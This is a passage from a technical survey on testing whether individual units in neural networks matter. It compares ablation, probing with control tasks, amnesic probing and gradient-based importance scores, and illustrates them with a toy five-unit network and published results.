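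*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses compensation to find backup attention heads. It removes the main heads, then looks for others that have become more important. The method's score is the chance that it ranks a true backup above another component, so guessing gives 0.5. Removing the main heads gave a score of about 0.94, while removing random sets of three heads that did similar damage gave 0.40, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced. The signal became clearer when the researchers held normalisation fixed, which rules out rescaling as its cause.

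Evidence on compensation outside language models is limited. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) removed whole layers from models that make predictions from tables of data. Accuracy often dropped right after the missing layer and sometimes recovered by the end of the network. In one of these models, TabPFN(2.5), accuracy usually did not recover after an early layer was removed.

Compensation also requires later layers. Each unit in a classifier's last hidden layer feeds directly into the scores, so if removing one has little effect, the reason must be something else, such as a copy in the same layer, a small weight or a wide margin.

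Retraining is different because it changes the weights. In the five-unit network with units 1 and 2 at zero, further training could raise unit 5's weight from 0 to 2, which would return the scores to 2.5 for cats and −1.5 for dogs. With unit 4 at zero, training could restore the same scores by raising the bias to −1.5. A test that allows retraining could therefore show no loss in either case.

### Removing only part of a unit's activity

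If a unit responds to several classes at different levels, removing it altogether may harm them all. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, therefore set a unit to zero only if its activation lay in the range

μ_c − 2.5σ_c to μ_c + 2.5σ_c

where μ_c and σ_c are its mean and standard deviation on the target class. They tried this on language models that classify text. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a version of GPT-2 trained to sort news into four topics. For each topic, the researchers selected the half of the units in a late layer that responded to it most strongly.

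| Target topic | Always zero: target, others | Zero within range: target, others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −92.0, −23.1 | −91.9, −1.9 |
| 1 | −92.6, −25.3 | −91.2, −5.4 |
| 2 | −69.6, −11.0 | −67.8, −9.7 |
| 3 | −94.0, −2.4 | −88.7, −8.0 |

Limiting the range reduced accuracy on the target topic nearly as much as full removal did, and usually reduced accuracy on the other topics less. For topic 3, however, limiting the range caused larger losses on the other topics than full removal did, and the average probability of their correct labels fell by 51 points instead of 4.

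Some of this precision is built into the method. If a unit has the same activation on every cat, its range for cats is a single value, and any class with a different activation is unaffected by definition. The small losses on other classes show mainly that the classes occupy different ranges, which recordings would also show. The method isn't a full ablation, because whether the unit is set to zero depends on the input. It also can't separate classes that share a range. Unit 4 of the five-unit network always has an activation of 4, so its range for cats also includes its activation on every dog.

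In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) asked which pictures account for a unit's effect. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on every picture in the ImageNet validation set. The table shows how much of the total change came from the pictures that activated the channel most.

| Pictures with the highest activations | All layers | Last group of layers |
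|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 pictures) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

A single ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of these pictures. If most channels were detectors that mattered for only one class, the top 0.2% should account for most of the effect. One channel in the last group of layers had its highest activations on snow and skiing and lower ones on dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at its top pictures would not expect its removal to affect the classification of dogs. However, Oikarinen and Weng added up changes regardless of sign, so many tiny gains and losses add to the total instead of nearly canceling out. Their total may therefore overstate the importance of pictures with moderate activations.

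### A control within the same input

The sudoku study described earlier, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, used a second cell on the same board as its control. The researchers chose the units from recorded activations. For every cell and every unit in the last feed-forward layer, they compared the unit's average activation when the cell had only one possible digit with its highest average for any other number of possible digits. The difference exceeded 3 for 91 units. Of the 81 cells, 71 had one such unit and ten had two.

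When the researchers held one cell's units at their means, the changes in the scores were better evidence than the changes in the probabilities. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when one cell's probability falls, the others rise even if their scores don't change.

The units are essential for filling in the cell, but they don't determine which digit goes there. Before the last feed-forward layer, the correct digit already had the highest score of the nine in 98.77% of cases. When a cell's unit became active, it raised the scores of all nine digits by nearly the same amount, so the model chose that cell and filled in the digit that already had the highest score. An image classifier could similarly have a unit that a class depends on, even though other units distinguish that class from similar ones.

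The researchers also removed attention heads that each covered one region of the board, such as three columns. Removing a head raised the scores of digits that would break the rules by 0.94 to 1.69 in its region and slightly lowered them in a comparable region. Pictures that contain both a cat and a dog would allow a similar control in an image classifier. If removing a set of units lowers the cat score but not the dog score on these pictures, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

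## What does reading the class from a unit show?

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the class from a network's activations. It shows whether a unit's activation contains enough information to identify the class, whereas ablation shows whether the network fails without the unit.

### The steps of a probing test

To probe a unit or a layer, a researcher

1. freezes the network, so that its weights no longer change;
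2. runs labelled pictures through it and records the activations;
3. trains a small classifier to predict the labels from these activations;
4. measures the accuracy of this classifier on other pictures.

The simplest probe is a threshold on one unit, which answers "cat" if the activation is above (or below) some value t. A linear probe reads a whole layer. It answers "cat" if

u · z + b > 0

where z is the list of activations and training sets the weights u and the constant b. A sparse probe is a linear probe in which at most k of the weights differ from zero, so it reads no more than k units.

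Choosing the best of many probes overstates that probe's accuracy. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, a unit unrelated to the class gives 50% accuracy on average. But on 200 pictures, the best of 512 such units would reach about 61% by chance, so the researcher needs to test the best unit on new pictures.

A linear probe on all the units in the last hidden layer should classify about as well as the network, because the network's own scores are linear in those units' activations. Probing only some of those units, or an earlier layer, is more informative.

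### Probing the five-unit network

For units 1, 2 and 5 of the five-unit network, a threshold of 1 separates cats from dogs perfectly. Units 3 and 4 have the same activation for both, so no threshold does better than 50%. The table compares the accuracy of these probes with the network's accuracy when the same units are held at their means.

| Units | Probe on these units | Probe on the other units | Network without these units |
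|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Unit 5 contains information about the class, but the network never uses it. The probe reads the class from unit 5 perfectly, as it does from units 1 and 2. After units 1 and 2 are removed, a probe can still read the class from unit 5, but the network classifies every picture as a cat.

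A linear probe on all five units has the same problem. If its training penalises large weights, the probe gives units 1, 2 and 5 equal weights, but the network's weights for them are 1, 1 and 0. The probe's weights therefore don't show which units the network uses.

Trained networks contain information that their task doesn't require. A probe recovered the ten original CIFAR-10 classes from a network trained on five merged classes, as described earlier. In language models, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes for a grammatical property did about equally well whether or not the model's task required it.

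### Sparse probes

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probes to look for units that respond to particular properties of a text, such as being in French. It tested more than 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Choosing the k units is the hard part, because a layer of 512 units has about 22 million possible sets of three. A quick method ranks units by how much their mean activation differs between inputs with and without the property. Gurnee and colleagues used this ranking to discard most units. For small k, they then searched the remaining units exactly for the best set. For larger k, they trained a probe on many units, dropped those with the smallest weights, and retrained on the rest, repeating this until k units were left.

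They scored the probes by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct and R (recall) the share of positive examples it finds. Plain accuracy would be misleading for rare properties. High recall with low precision suggests that a unit responds to something broader than the property, and the reverse suggests something narrower.

In early layers, combinations of several units represented common two-word phrases. Three units each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. In middle layers, single units seemed dedicated to broad properties, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Larger models needed fewer units per property on average, though this varied by property.

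Gurnee and colleagues also removed some of the single units by setting them to zero. In the smallest model, removing a French unit raised the loss on French text by 8% and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, it raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. Units that seem equally dedicated to a class when probed can therefore differ widely in importance.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a unit responds only to the property. One unit had an F1 above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score much. A unit that separates cats from dogs perfectly might respond just as strongly to foxes, and a test without foxes wouldn't show it.

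### Cheap screening and distributed codes

Gurnee and colleagues defend probing mainly as a quick way to find candidates for closer study. A researcher can record every unit in the network in one pass over the pictures, then use the recordings to test any unit for any class. Ablation needs a new run for each unit or set of units. Kousar and Zia needed two minutes per run, and at that rate removing 512 units one at a time would take about 17 hours.

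Probes can also detect a class encoded across several units, which removing units one at a time cannot distinguish from other kinds of dependence. If probes on single units fail but a probe on the whole layer succeeds, the class must be encoded in a combination of units. The two-unit network encodes its class this way, in the difference a − b, and the face-recognition network encodes gender this way.

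A probe that needs several units doesn't always indicate a distributed code in this sense. A layer may have no unit for "athlete" but separate units for football players, baseball players and so on, and a probe then needs all of them to recognise athletes. Checking which units are active together helps identify this case, because only one of them is on for each athlete. The check fails for a property that combines others, such as "living female footballer", which a layer may represent with one unit for each part.

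Sparse probes can also miss units the network needs. In the five-unit network, a probe with k = 1 picks unit 1, 2 or 5 and leaves out the other two, since they would add nothing. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the chosen units and probing again until the class is no longer readable. The quick ranking by mean difference can miss needed units for a different reason. In the two-unit network, it puts unit b last because b has the same average for cats and dogs, although the network fails without b.

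### Probes and removals in four image networks

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in *Much Easier Said Than Done* by applying both to the same groups of units. They studied AlexNet with 50 ImageNet classes, and VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 with eight classes each.

For every class and layer, they measured each unit's selectivity, defined here as its mean activation on the class minus its mean on other classes, and its magnitude, which is its mean activation over all pictures. They divided the units into four equal groups by selectivity, then divided each of those into four by magnitude, which gave 16 groups of the same size. They then trained a linear probe on each group to recognise the class. Separately, they set each group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all its classes.

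Probes did best on groups of units with strong selectivity in either direction, including units that responded much more to other classes than to the class in question. But in all four networks, removal did the most damage when the group was both the most selective for the class and the most active, and the damage was usually far greater than for neighbouring groups. In one layer of AlexNet, removing this group lowered the correct class's rank by almost 300 places for pictures of bookcases. For juncos, a kind of bird, removing a group never lowered the rank by more than 60 places in any layer.

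The two methods therefore overlap only partly. Probes read the class well from the group whose removal does the most damage, but they read it just as well from other groups that the network can lose without much harm to the class. Hayne and colleagues suggest that this overlap is why probes are somewhat useful despite the mismatch. The overlap was looser in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where removing several other groups also caused large falls. In MobileNetV2, these included very active groups with little selectivity.

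Part of the mismatch may come from removing units by setting them to zero. This changes very active units most and barely changes units that are already close to zero on the class in question, as units that prefer other classes often are. Removing these near-zero units might instead make the network mistake other pictures for that class, but Hayne and colleagues averaged the damage only over pictures of the class itself.

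### Control tasks with random labels

A probe with many weights may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained each probe on meaningless labels. The real task was to identify the part of speech of words from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the one assigned to each word.

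| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large one does almost as well on random labels, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on random labels "selectivity", which is unrelated to class selectivity. Comparing layers by this gap instead of by accuracy can reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's advantage in accuracy may arise partly because the probe can identify each word more easily from that layer.

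Control tasks are still a standard check. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a small gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task leaves it unclear whether the probe has used relevant structure or spurious features. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes the use of random labels because they make the control task look nothing like language. For example, the word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorisation.

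A high score on random labels may also come from the network's activations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this small gap made it the least trustworthy of the probes compared, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite.

The same problem would arise in an image classifier whose last layer has undergone neural collapse. The natural control gives each class a random label, such as A for cats and birds and B for dogs. The class means in a collapsed layer are spread out so evenly that a linear probe can learn any such labelling perfectly. The gap would be zero, even though the layer represents the real classes as clearly as possible.

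### Good probes with bad rankings

Researchers often use a probe to rank units by importance, then check the ranking by how well the same probe performs with only the top units. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking. They freely combined two kinds of probe with three rankings in 156 tests on grammatical properties such as tense and gender. They also reversed each ranking to put the least useful units first.

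In about half of the tests, proper rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones, as hoped. In the other half, one probe with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the other probe with its own best ranking. A high accuracy from the "top 50 units" may therefore be due more to the probe than to those units.

Antverg and Belinkov then dropped the probes and changed the top-ranked units inside the model, a version of BERT with 768 units per layer. Setting units to zero was uninformative, because in most tests the model could lose 200 to 400 of them without any change in its errors. So they shifted each unit towards its average for a different value of the property, for instance from feminine to masculine:

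new activation = activation + α_i × (mean for new value − mean for old value)

where α_i is larger for units higher in the ranking. For Spanish gender in an early layer, shifting 50 units changed the model's output to the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of cases. Setting 50 units to zero never did.

The simplest ranking, which orders units by the difference between their two class means, found the most influential units, although it was only mediocre by probe accuracy. However, α_i was 8 for the top unit, so a typical activation moved eight times the distance between the two means. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, where 1 is the original value and −1 is the value for the other class, that is a dose of −15. The units can change the output when pushed that far, but this is weaker evidence that the model relies on them within their normal range.

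### Removing the information that a probe reads

Amnesic probing combines a probe with a removal. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, first trained a linear probe for a property on the last layer of BERT. They then deleted the direction the probe used. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, this replaces the activations z by

z − (u · z) u

which leaves nothing for the probe to read. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they trained one, deleted its direction too, and continued until no linear probe beat the most frequent label. Finally they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

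The control was to delete the same number of random directions. The intact model predicted about 94% of words correctly. This score is high because BERT could see the word in this version of the test.

| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before | Directions deleted | Words correct after | Words correct, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
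| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to which information BERT relied on. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy and damage from deletion were practically uncorrelated, though six is a very small sample.

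The method may delete much more than the property. BERT has 768 units in this layer, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests. For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones, so those results would not be evidence that BERT used either property.

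Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried a method that removes less. It deletes one direction per label, from the mean of all other examples to the mean for that label. For the detailed part of speech, this took 45 directions instead of 765. Word prediction accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% when they deleted 45 random directions. This confirmed that BERT uses the property, but the loss was 29 points rather than the 80 found with the original method. A third method, LEACE, gave similar results.

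Deleting too little is also a risk. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether information is necessary. Suppose a probe on the five-unit network reads the class perfectly from unit 5 alone. Deleting its direction sets unit 5 to zero, and the network still labels every picture correctly, so a researcher might conclude that the network doesn't use this information. But a new probe can still read the class perfectly from unit 1. Now suppose another perfect probe on the same layer gives equal weights to units 1, 2 and 5. Deleting its direction sets all three units to zero on cats, and the network misses every cat, so the researcher might conclude the opposite.

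### Direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared probes with interventions in a vision transformer that counts up to ten objects. The network keeps a list of activations for each patch of the picture, and one extra list, the classification token, from which it computes the answer. Huang and Chang copied a patch's activations from a picture with two objects into the same place in a picture with one, and checked whether the answer changed from one to two.

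In the middle layers, copying a patch that contained an object present in both pictures often changed the answer, even though probes decoded the count poorly from such patches. In the last layers, probes on object patches were over 90% accurate, but copying those patches had no effect. By then the classification token had already received the information it used from the patches, and the count left in them was no longer used. Huang and Chang found the reverse order in the token itself, where probes could decode the count several layers before copying the token could change the answer.

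The patches in the middle layers may contain relevant information even though the probes did poorly there. The probes had to identify the exact count from one to ten, while the copying test often required only distinguishing one from two. With three or four objects, copying patches shifted the answer but rarely restored the correct count, which suggests that these patches contain a rough count.

The way researchers train a probe also affects whether it finds a direction the network uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed linear probes that predict a number. If v is one of the layer's principal components, the probe's weight along v is

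w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activation along v and the target, σ² the variance along v, n the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, λ is zero, and a tiny accidental covariance can produce a large weight if the activation hardly varies. With 8,000 examples and a target with a variance of 1, an irrelevant direction typically gets a weight of about 0.01 if its standard deviation is 1, but about 1.1 if it is 0.01.

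They tested this in Llama-2-7B, using people's birth years. For pairs of people, they replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with the other's, and checked whether the decade the model predicted changed accordingly.

| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Probe with penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 |
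| Direction trained on the swaps themselves | 0.689 | 6.4 |

Errors are mean squared errors, and without any swap the error in the decade is also 13.7. So the direction found by the probe that predicted the year best had no useful effect on the output. Some of that probe's accuracy came from overfitting, because Emneby and colleagues trained and scored the probes on the same 8,000 names. With 4,096 weights, such a probe would explain about half of the variance in that sample even if the activations were random numbers. But they found the same pattern in a small artificial model for which they could use every possible input, so sampling error cannot be the whole explanation.

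Too strong a penalty would suppress a useful direction such as a − b in the two-unit network. Under a very strong penalty, the probe's weights become proportional to each unit's covariance with the class. Unit b's covariance is zero, so the probe would read only unit a, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 55.6%. Emneby and colleagues don't assume that networks prefer high-variance directions, and they recommend choosing the penalty based on the effect of interventions.

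Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and ranked them in two ways, by how closely they align with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top 100 features in each ranking included 12 that appeared in both, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

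Removing features on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer for 6%, and removing random ones changed it for 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest, the three figures were, in the same order, 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. Alignment with a probe is therefore some evidence of influence, since removing even the features on the probe's list alone had far more effect than removing random ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found no such effect in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, where removing 168 features that mattered only to a sentiment probe moved the probe's score from −0.47 to 2.40 but changed none of the model's outputs.

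### Selective units in a model for radar images

In tasks other than classification, too, a unit can respond to something without being useful. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a vision transformer that fills in hidden parts of radar images. These images contain speckle, a grainy noise that worsens the model's reconstructions. Singh and Krishna found 36 units that responded selectively to speckle, which makes them obvious candidates for repair.

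They generated the scenes themselves, so they could run the model on the same scene with and without speckle. They then copied the activations of chosen units from the run without speckle into the run with it, and measured how much of the lost reconstruction quality this recovered.

| Units restored to their clean activations | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 36 speckle-selective units | −2.5% |
| 64 units in the first feed-forward layer, chosen by estimated effect on the reconstruction | 44.1% |
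| 64 units in the same layer, chosen by how much speckle changes them | 29.1% |
| 64 random units in the same layer | 0.2% to 5.1% |

Restoring the selective units made the reconstruction slightly worse. When Singh and Krishna restored the 64 effective units and held the selective ones at their noisy values, 96.5% of the gain remained. Giving the 64 units clean activations from a different scene made the reconstruction worse, even when the change was scaled to the same size, so these units carried information about the particular scene.

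Singh and Krishna chose the selective units by surveying responses rather than by training a probe, but a threshold on such a unit would be a probe for speckle. Holding a unit at its noisy value leaves its contribution in place, so the experiment shows that the image can improve without these units changing, but not that the model could do without them. The 64 effective units were also specific to the task. When Singh and Krishna used the same model to classify land cover, restoring those units brought no clear gain, while restoring the whole layer recovered about 22% of the loss.

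## Which sequence of tests tells the explanations apart?

Each removal takes a new run of the network, and each probe has to learn its own weights. It therefore makes sense to first rule out dead, constant and unread units with tests that take less computation, and then remove only the units that are left. The tests that take the least computation are scores that a researcher can calculate from the weights and one pass over the pictures.

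### Scores that need no removal

The simplest score is the weight norm, the total size of a unit's incoming weights:

norm_i = Σ_j |v_ij|

where v_ij is the weight from input j into unit i. Zhou and colleagues found that it predicted both overall and single-class losses in their scene classifier. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* likewise reports that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicates its importance. But the norm takes no account of the pictures or of the outgoing weights, so a dead or unread unit can have a high norm. The rescaling described earlier, with larger incoming weights and smaller outgoing ones, also changes the norm but not the network's output.

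A second score multiplies the activation by the gradient:

contribution_i = z_i × ∂s/∂z_i

where z_i is the unit's activation on a picture and s the score of the class. In the last hidden layer, this is exactly how much the score falls if the unit is set to zero. In earlier layers it is only an estimate, because the gradient holds only for small changes. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 and a later unit outputs max(0, z − 3), which adds to the score with a weight of 1. The estimated contribution is 4, but setting the unit to zero lowers the score by only 1.

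Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, leave out the activation and average the gradient alone over a set of pictures P, such as all pictures of one class:

influence_i = average over P of ∂f/∂z_i

Here f is the quantity the researcher wants to explain. It can be the network's output for one class or the difference between its outputs for two classes. Explaining the difference shows, for example, why the network outputs "sports car" rather than "convertible".

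The table gives the scores for the five-unit network, with the cat score as the quantity to explain.

| Score | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on cats | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Influence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient on cats | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The same, minus its value on dogs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Influence identifies the unread unit 5 but gives the dead unit 3 and the constant unit 4 the same value as units 1 and 2. Multiplying influence by the activation rules out unit 3, and then subtracting the value on dogs rules out unit 4. The resulting score still can't show that units 1 and 2 are copies, and it gives zero to unit b of the two-unit network, as a ranking by mean difference does.

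If f is a probability instead of a score, influence depends mostly on the pictures the network is unsure about. With two classes, the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "cat". This factor is 0.07 at a cat score of 2.5 and 0.007 at a score of 5.

Information-based scores use only the activations and the labels. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, recorded only whether each unit was on or off (T) and calculated its mutual information with the class Y:

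I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about whether the unit is on, and H(T | Y) the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. It is zero for dead and constant units. It is also zero for any unit that is always on, even if its activation separates the classes. Amjad and colleagues add two failures of their own. Two copies both get a high value, even if the network needs only one. And if the class depends on whether exactly one of two units is on, each unit alone can have a mutual information of zero, although together they determine the class.

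They tested the score on fully connected networks. For each setting, they trained 50 networks on MNIST or FashionMNIST and 35 on CIFAR-10, each from different random starting weights. Within a layer of ReLU units, removing units with high mutual information usually did more damage than removing those with low mutual information. Across layers, this relation could disappear or reverse, because units in later layers had more information about the class but were also more redundant. Scores of this kind are therefore useful for ranking units within a layer, but not for comparing layers.

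### Recognising a class from 1% of a layer

Leino and colleagues tested whether a few influential units are enough to recognise a class, using the first fully connected layer (4,096 units) of a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet. For each class, they kept the units with the most positive and the most negative influence, set the rest to zero, and counted any answer other than the class as "not this class". They then repeated the test, keeping instead the units with the highest average activation on the class. The table gives the share of pictures that the network recognised in each of five randomly chosen classes.

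| Class | Whole network | Best set chosen by influence | Best set chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 14% | 71% | 21% |
| Bonnet | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| Park bench | 52% | 71% | 63% |
| Sloth bear | 36% | 75% | 44% |
| Pelican | 65% | 95% | 79% |

The best sets chosen by influence contained less than a quarter of the layer, and as few as 1% of the units, about 41, could match the whole network. Sets chosen by activation needed at least half of the layer to match it, and with about 1% of the units they recognised none of the pictures.

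The comparison is good evidence that influence is a better guide than activation, but the recall figures are probably too high. Leino and colleagues tried many set sizes and reported the best result, and they don't mention using separate pictures to choose the size. They also report no false positives for any class, which is surprising for a network with 1,000 classes.

The small sets show which units are sufficient to classify a picture, but not which units the whole network uses. They did better than the whole network, probably because some of the discarded units carried evidence for other classes. In a separate test, Leino and colleagues switched units off in order of influence, and the output for the class fell steeply. It fell almost as fast when they used one ranking for the whole class as when they ranked the units separately for each picture. So mostly the same units mattered across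 the pictures in a class, as the detector view predicts.

### Large weights and important weights

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues asked whether the largest weights in LeNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are also the ones that accuracy depends on. They ranked all weights by size, then by how much accuracy fell when each was set to zero. On CIFAR-10, the top tenths of the two rankings shared slightly more than 25% of their weights. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so size predicts importance, but weakly.

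Part of the mismatch may be noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing one weight from a large network hardly changes its accuracy, which makes the second ranking unreliable for the ResNets. An unreliable ranking would lower the overlap even if large weights were the important ones.

They also changed a tenth of the weights at a time without removing them. These are the losses in accuracy, in percentage points, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

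| Change | Largest tenth | Smallest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 45.2 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Divide by a constant | 79.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

Division changes large weights most, so a big loss in that test partly reflects the size of the change. Adding a constant changes all weights by the same amount, which makes it the fairer comparison. In that test, the largest tenth of the weights still mattered far more than the rest.

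Chen and colleagues applied the retraining test described earlier to narrower bands within the largest tenth. In the ResNets, removing a band around the top 0.1% caused lasting damage, but the networks recovered almost fully from losing any other band. It is unclear how much lasting damage comes from removing the whole tenth, because the abstract gives a loss of 10% to 20%, while the results describe both ResNets falling to chance on CIFAR-10. The paper does not report how much the results vary between runs.

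Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that setting one weight to zero differs from switching off a unit, which has many weights, and they leave the removal of whole units to future work. Their results are a reason to doubt weight size as a guide, but their experiments don't cover the weight norm of a unit.

### Three measures that disagree

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared activation, class selectivity and damage from removal in the same networks. They trained a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers on each of three datasets: MNIST, handwritten Japanese characters and FashionMNIST. To measure how far a unit's removal affects one class in particular, they adapted the selectivity formula:

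(Δ_max − Δ_rest) / (Δ_max + Δ_rest)

where Δ_max is the largest change in any class's accuracy and Δ_rest the average change in the others. They then drew a map on which units with similar activations lie close together, and coloured it by each measure in turn.

The three maps highlighted different units. The units most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active on it, and neither group matched the units whose removal most affected its classification. Meyes and colleagues conclude that none of the three measures is enough to establish a unit's importance. Removal is not enough, they argue, because the damage doesn't show whether a unit matters by itself or as part of a longer path through the network.

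The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly visual. It comes from only one network per dataset, with no reported correlations between the three measures. The damage measure also ignores the size of the loss. A unit whose removal harms only one class gets a value of 1, whether the network then misclassifies one more of that class's pictures or half of them. Some disagreement also comes from the method, which records activations at every position of a feature map but removes the whole map.

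### An order for the tests

Since no single measure is enough, the tests have to build on one another:

1. Record every unit on pictures of all classes. A unit that doesn't vary at all is dead or constant.
2. Check the outgoing influence of the others on the gap between the class's score and its rivals' scores. If it is close to zero on every picture, the unit is unread.
3. Group the remaining units whose activations match, and check whether a combination of other units can reproduce any of them.
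4. Remove each unit alone, then together with its group, once with zeros and once with means. Compare the damage with that from random sets.
5. Probe the unit, its group and the rest of the layer.
6. Repeat the tests on new pictures and on networks trained from other random starting weights.

In the five-unit network, step 1 rules out units 3 and 4, and step 2 rules out unit 5. Step 3 puts units 1 and 2 in one group. If the researcher counts errors on both classes, step 4 shows that the network needs one of these two units but not both. Step 5 confirms that each of them encodes the class.

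Steps 1 and 2 should exclude only clear cases. Unit b of the two-unit network, for example, varies from picture to picture and has a large influence, so it stays in until step 4.

Removing units together can also distinguish a layer with many inactive units from one with many redundant units. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Amjad and colleagues trained, about 70 of the 250 units in the third hidden layer were active. Removing those 70 made classification impossible, and removing all the others had almost no effect. In the fourth hidden layer, they had to remove about 250 of the most informative of its 500 units to destroy classification, although 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. So most units in the third layer were inactive, while many in the fourth were active but redundant.

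For the probes in step 5, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a comparison with networks that have random weights. If B such networks give the results T_1 to T_B and the trained network gives T, then

p = (1 + number of T_b that are at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper applied the test to probes that used BERT's layers to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised networks. A probe can apparently get a good deal of information from the input words even if the network has learned nothing.

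Individual units can't be matched by number across networks in step 6, because unit 12 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 12 in another. The pattern should recur, however. For example, each network should have a few units whose removal mainly affects the classification of bedrooms.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that the unit's contribution is large enough to decide some labels. If the margins are wide, removing even a detector can leave accuracy unchanged, so the gap between scores is the better measure. An asterisk marks predictions with exceptions, explained below.

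| Test | Detector | Copy | Dead | Constant | Unread | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differs between classes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Often slightly |
| Outgoing influence on the gap | Yes | Yes | No effect while off | Same shift for all classes | None | Yes |
| Matching units in the layer | None | At least one | None | None | Possible | Possible |
| Removed alone, zero | Loss | Little loss* | No loss | Possible loss | No loss | Small or large loss* |
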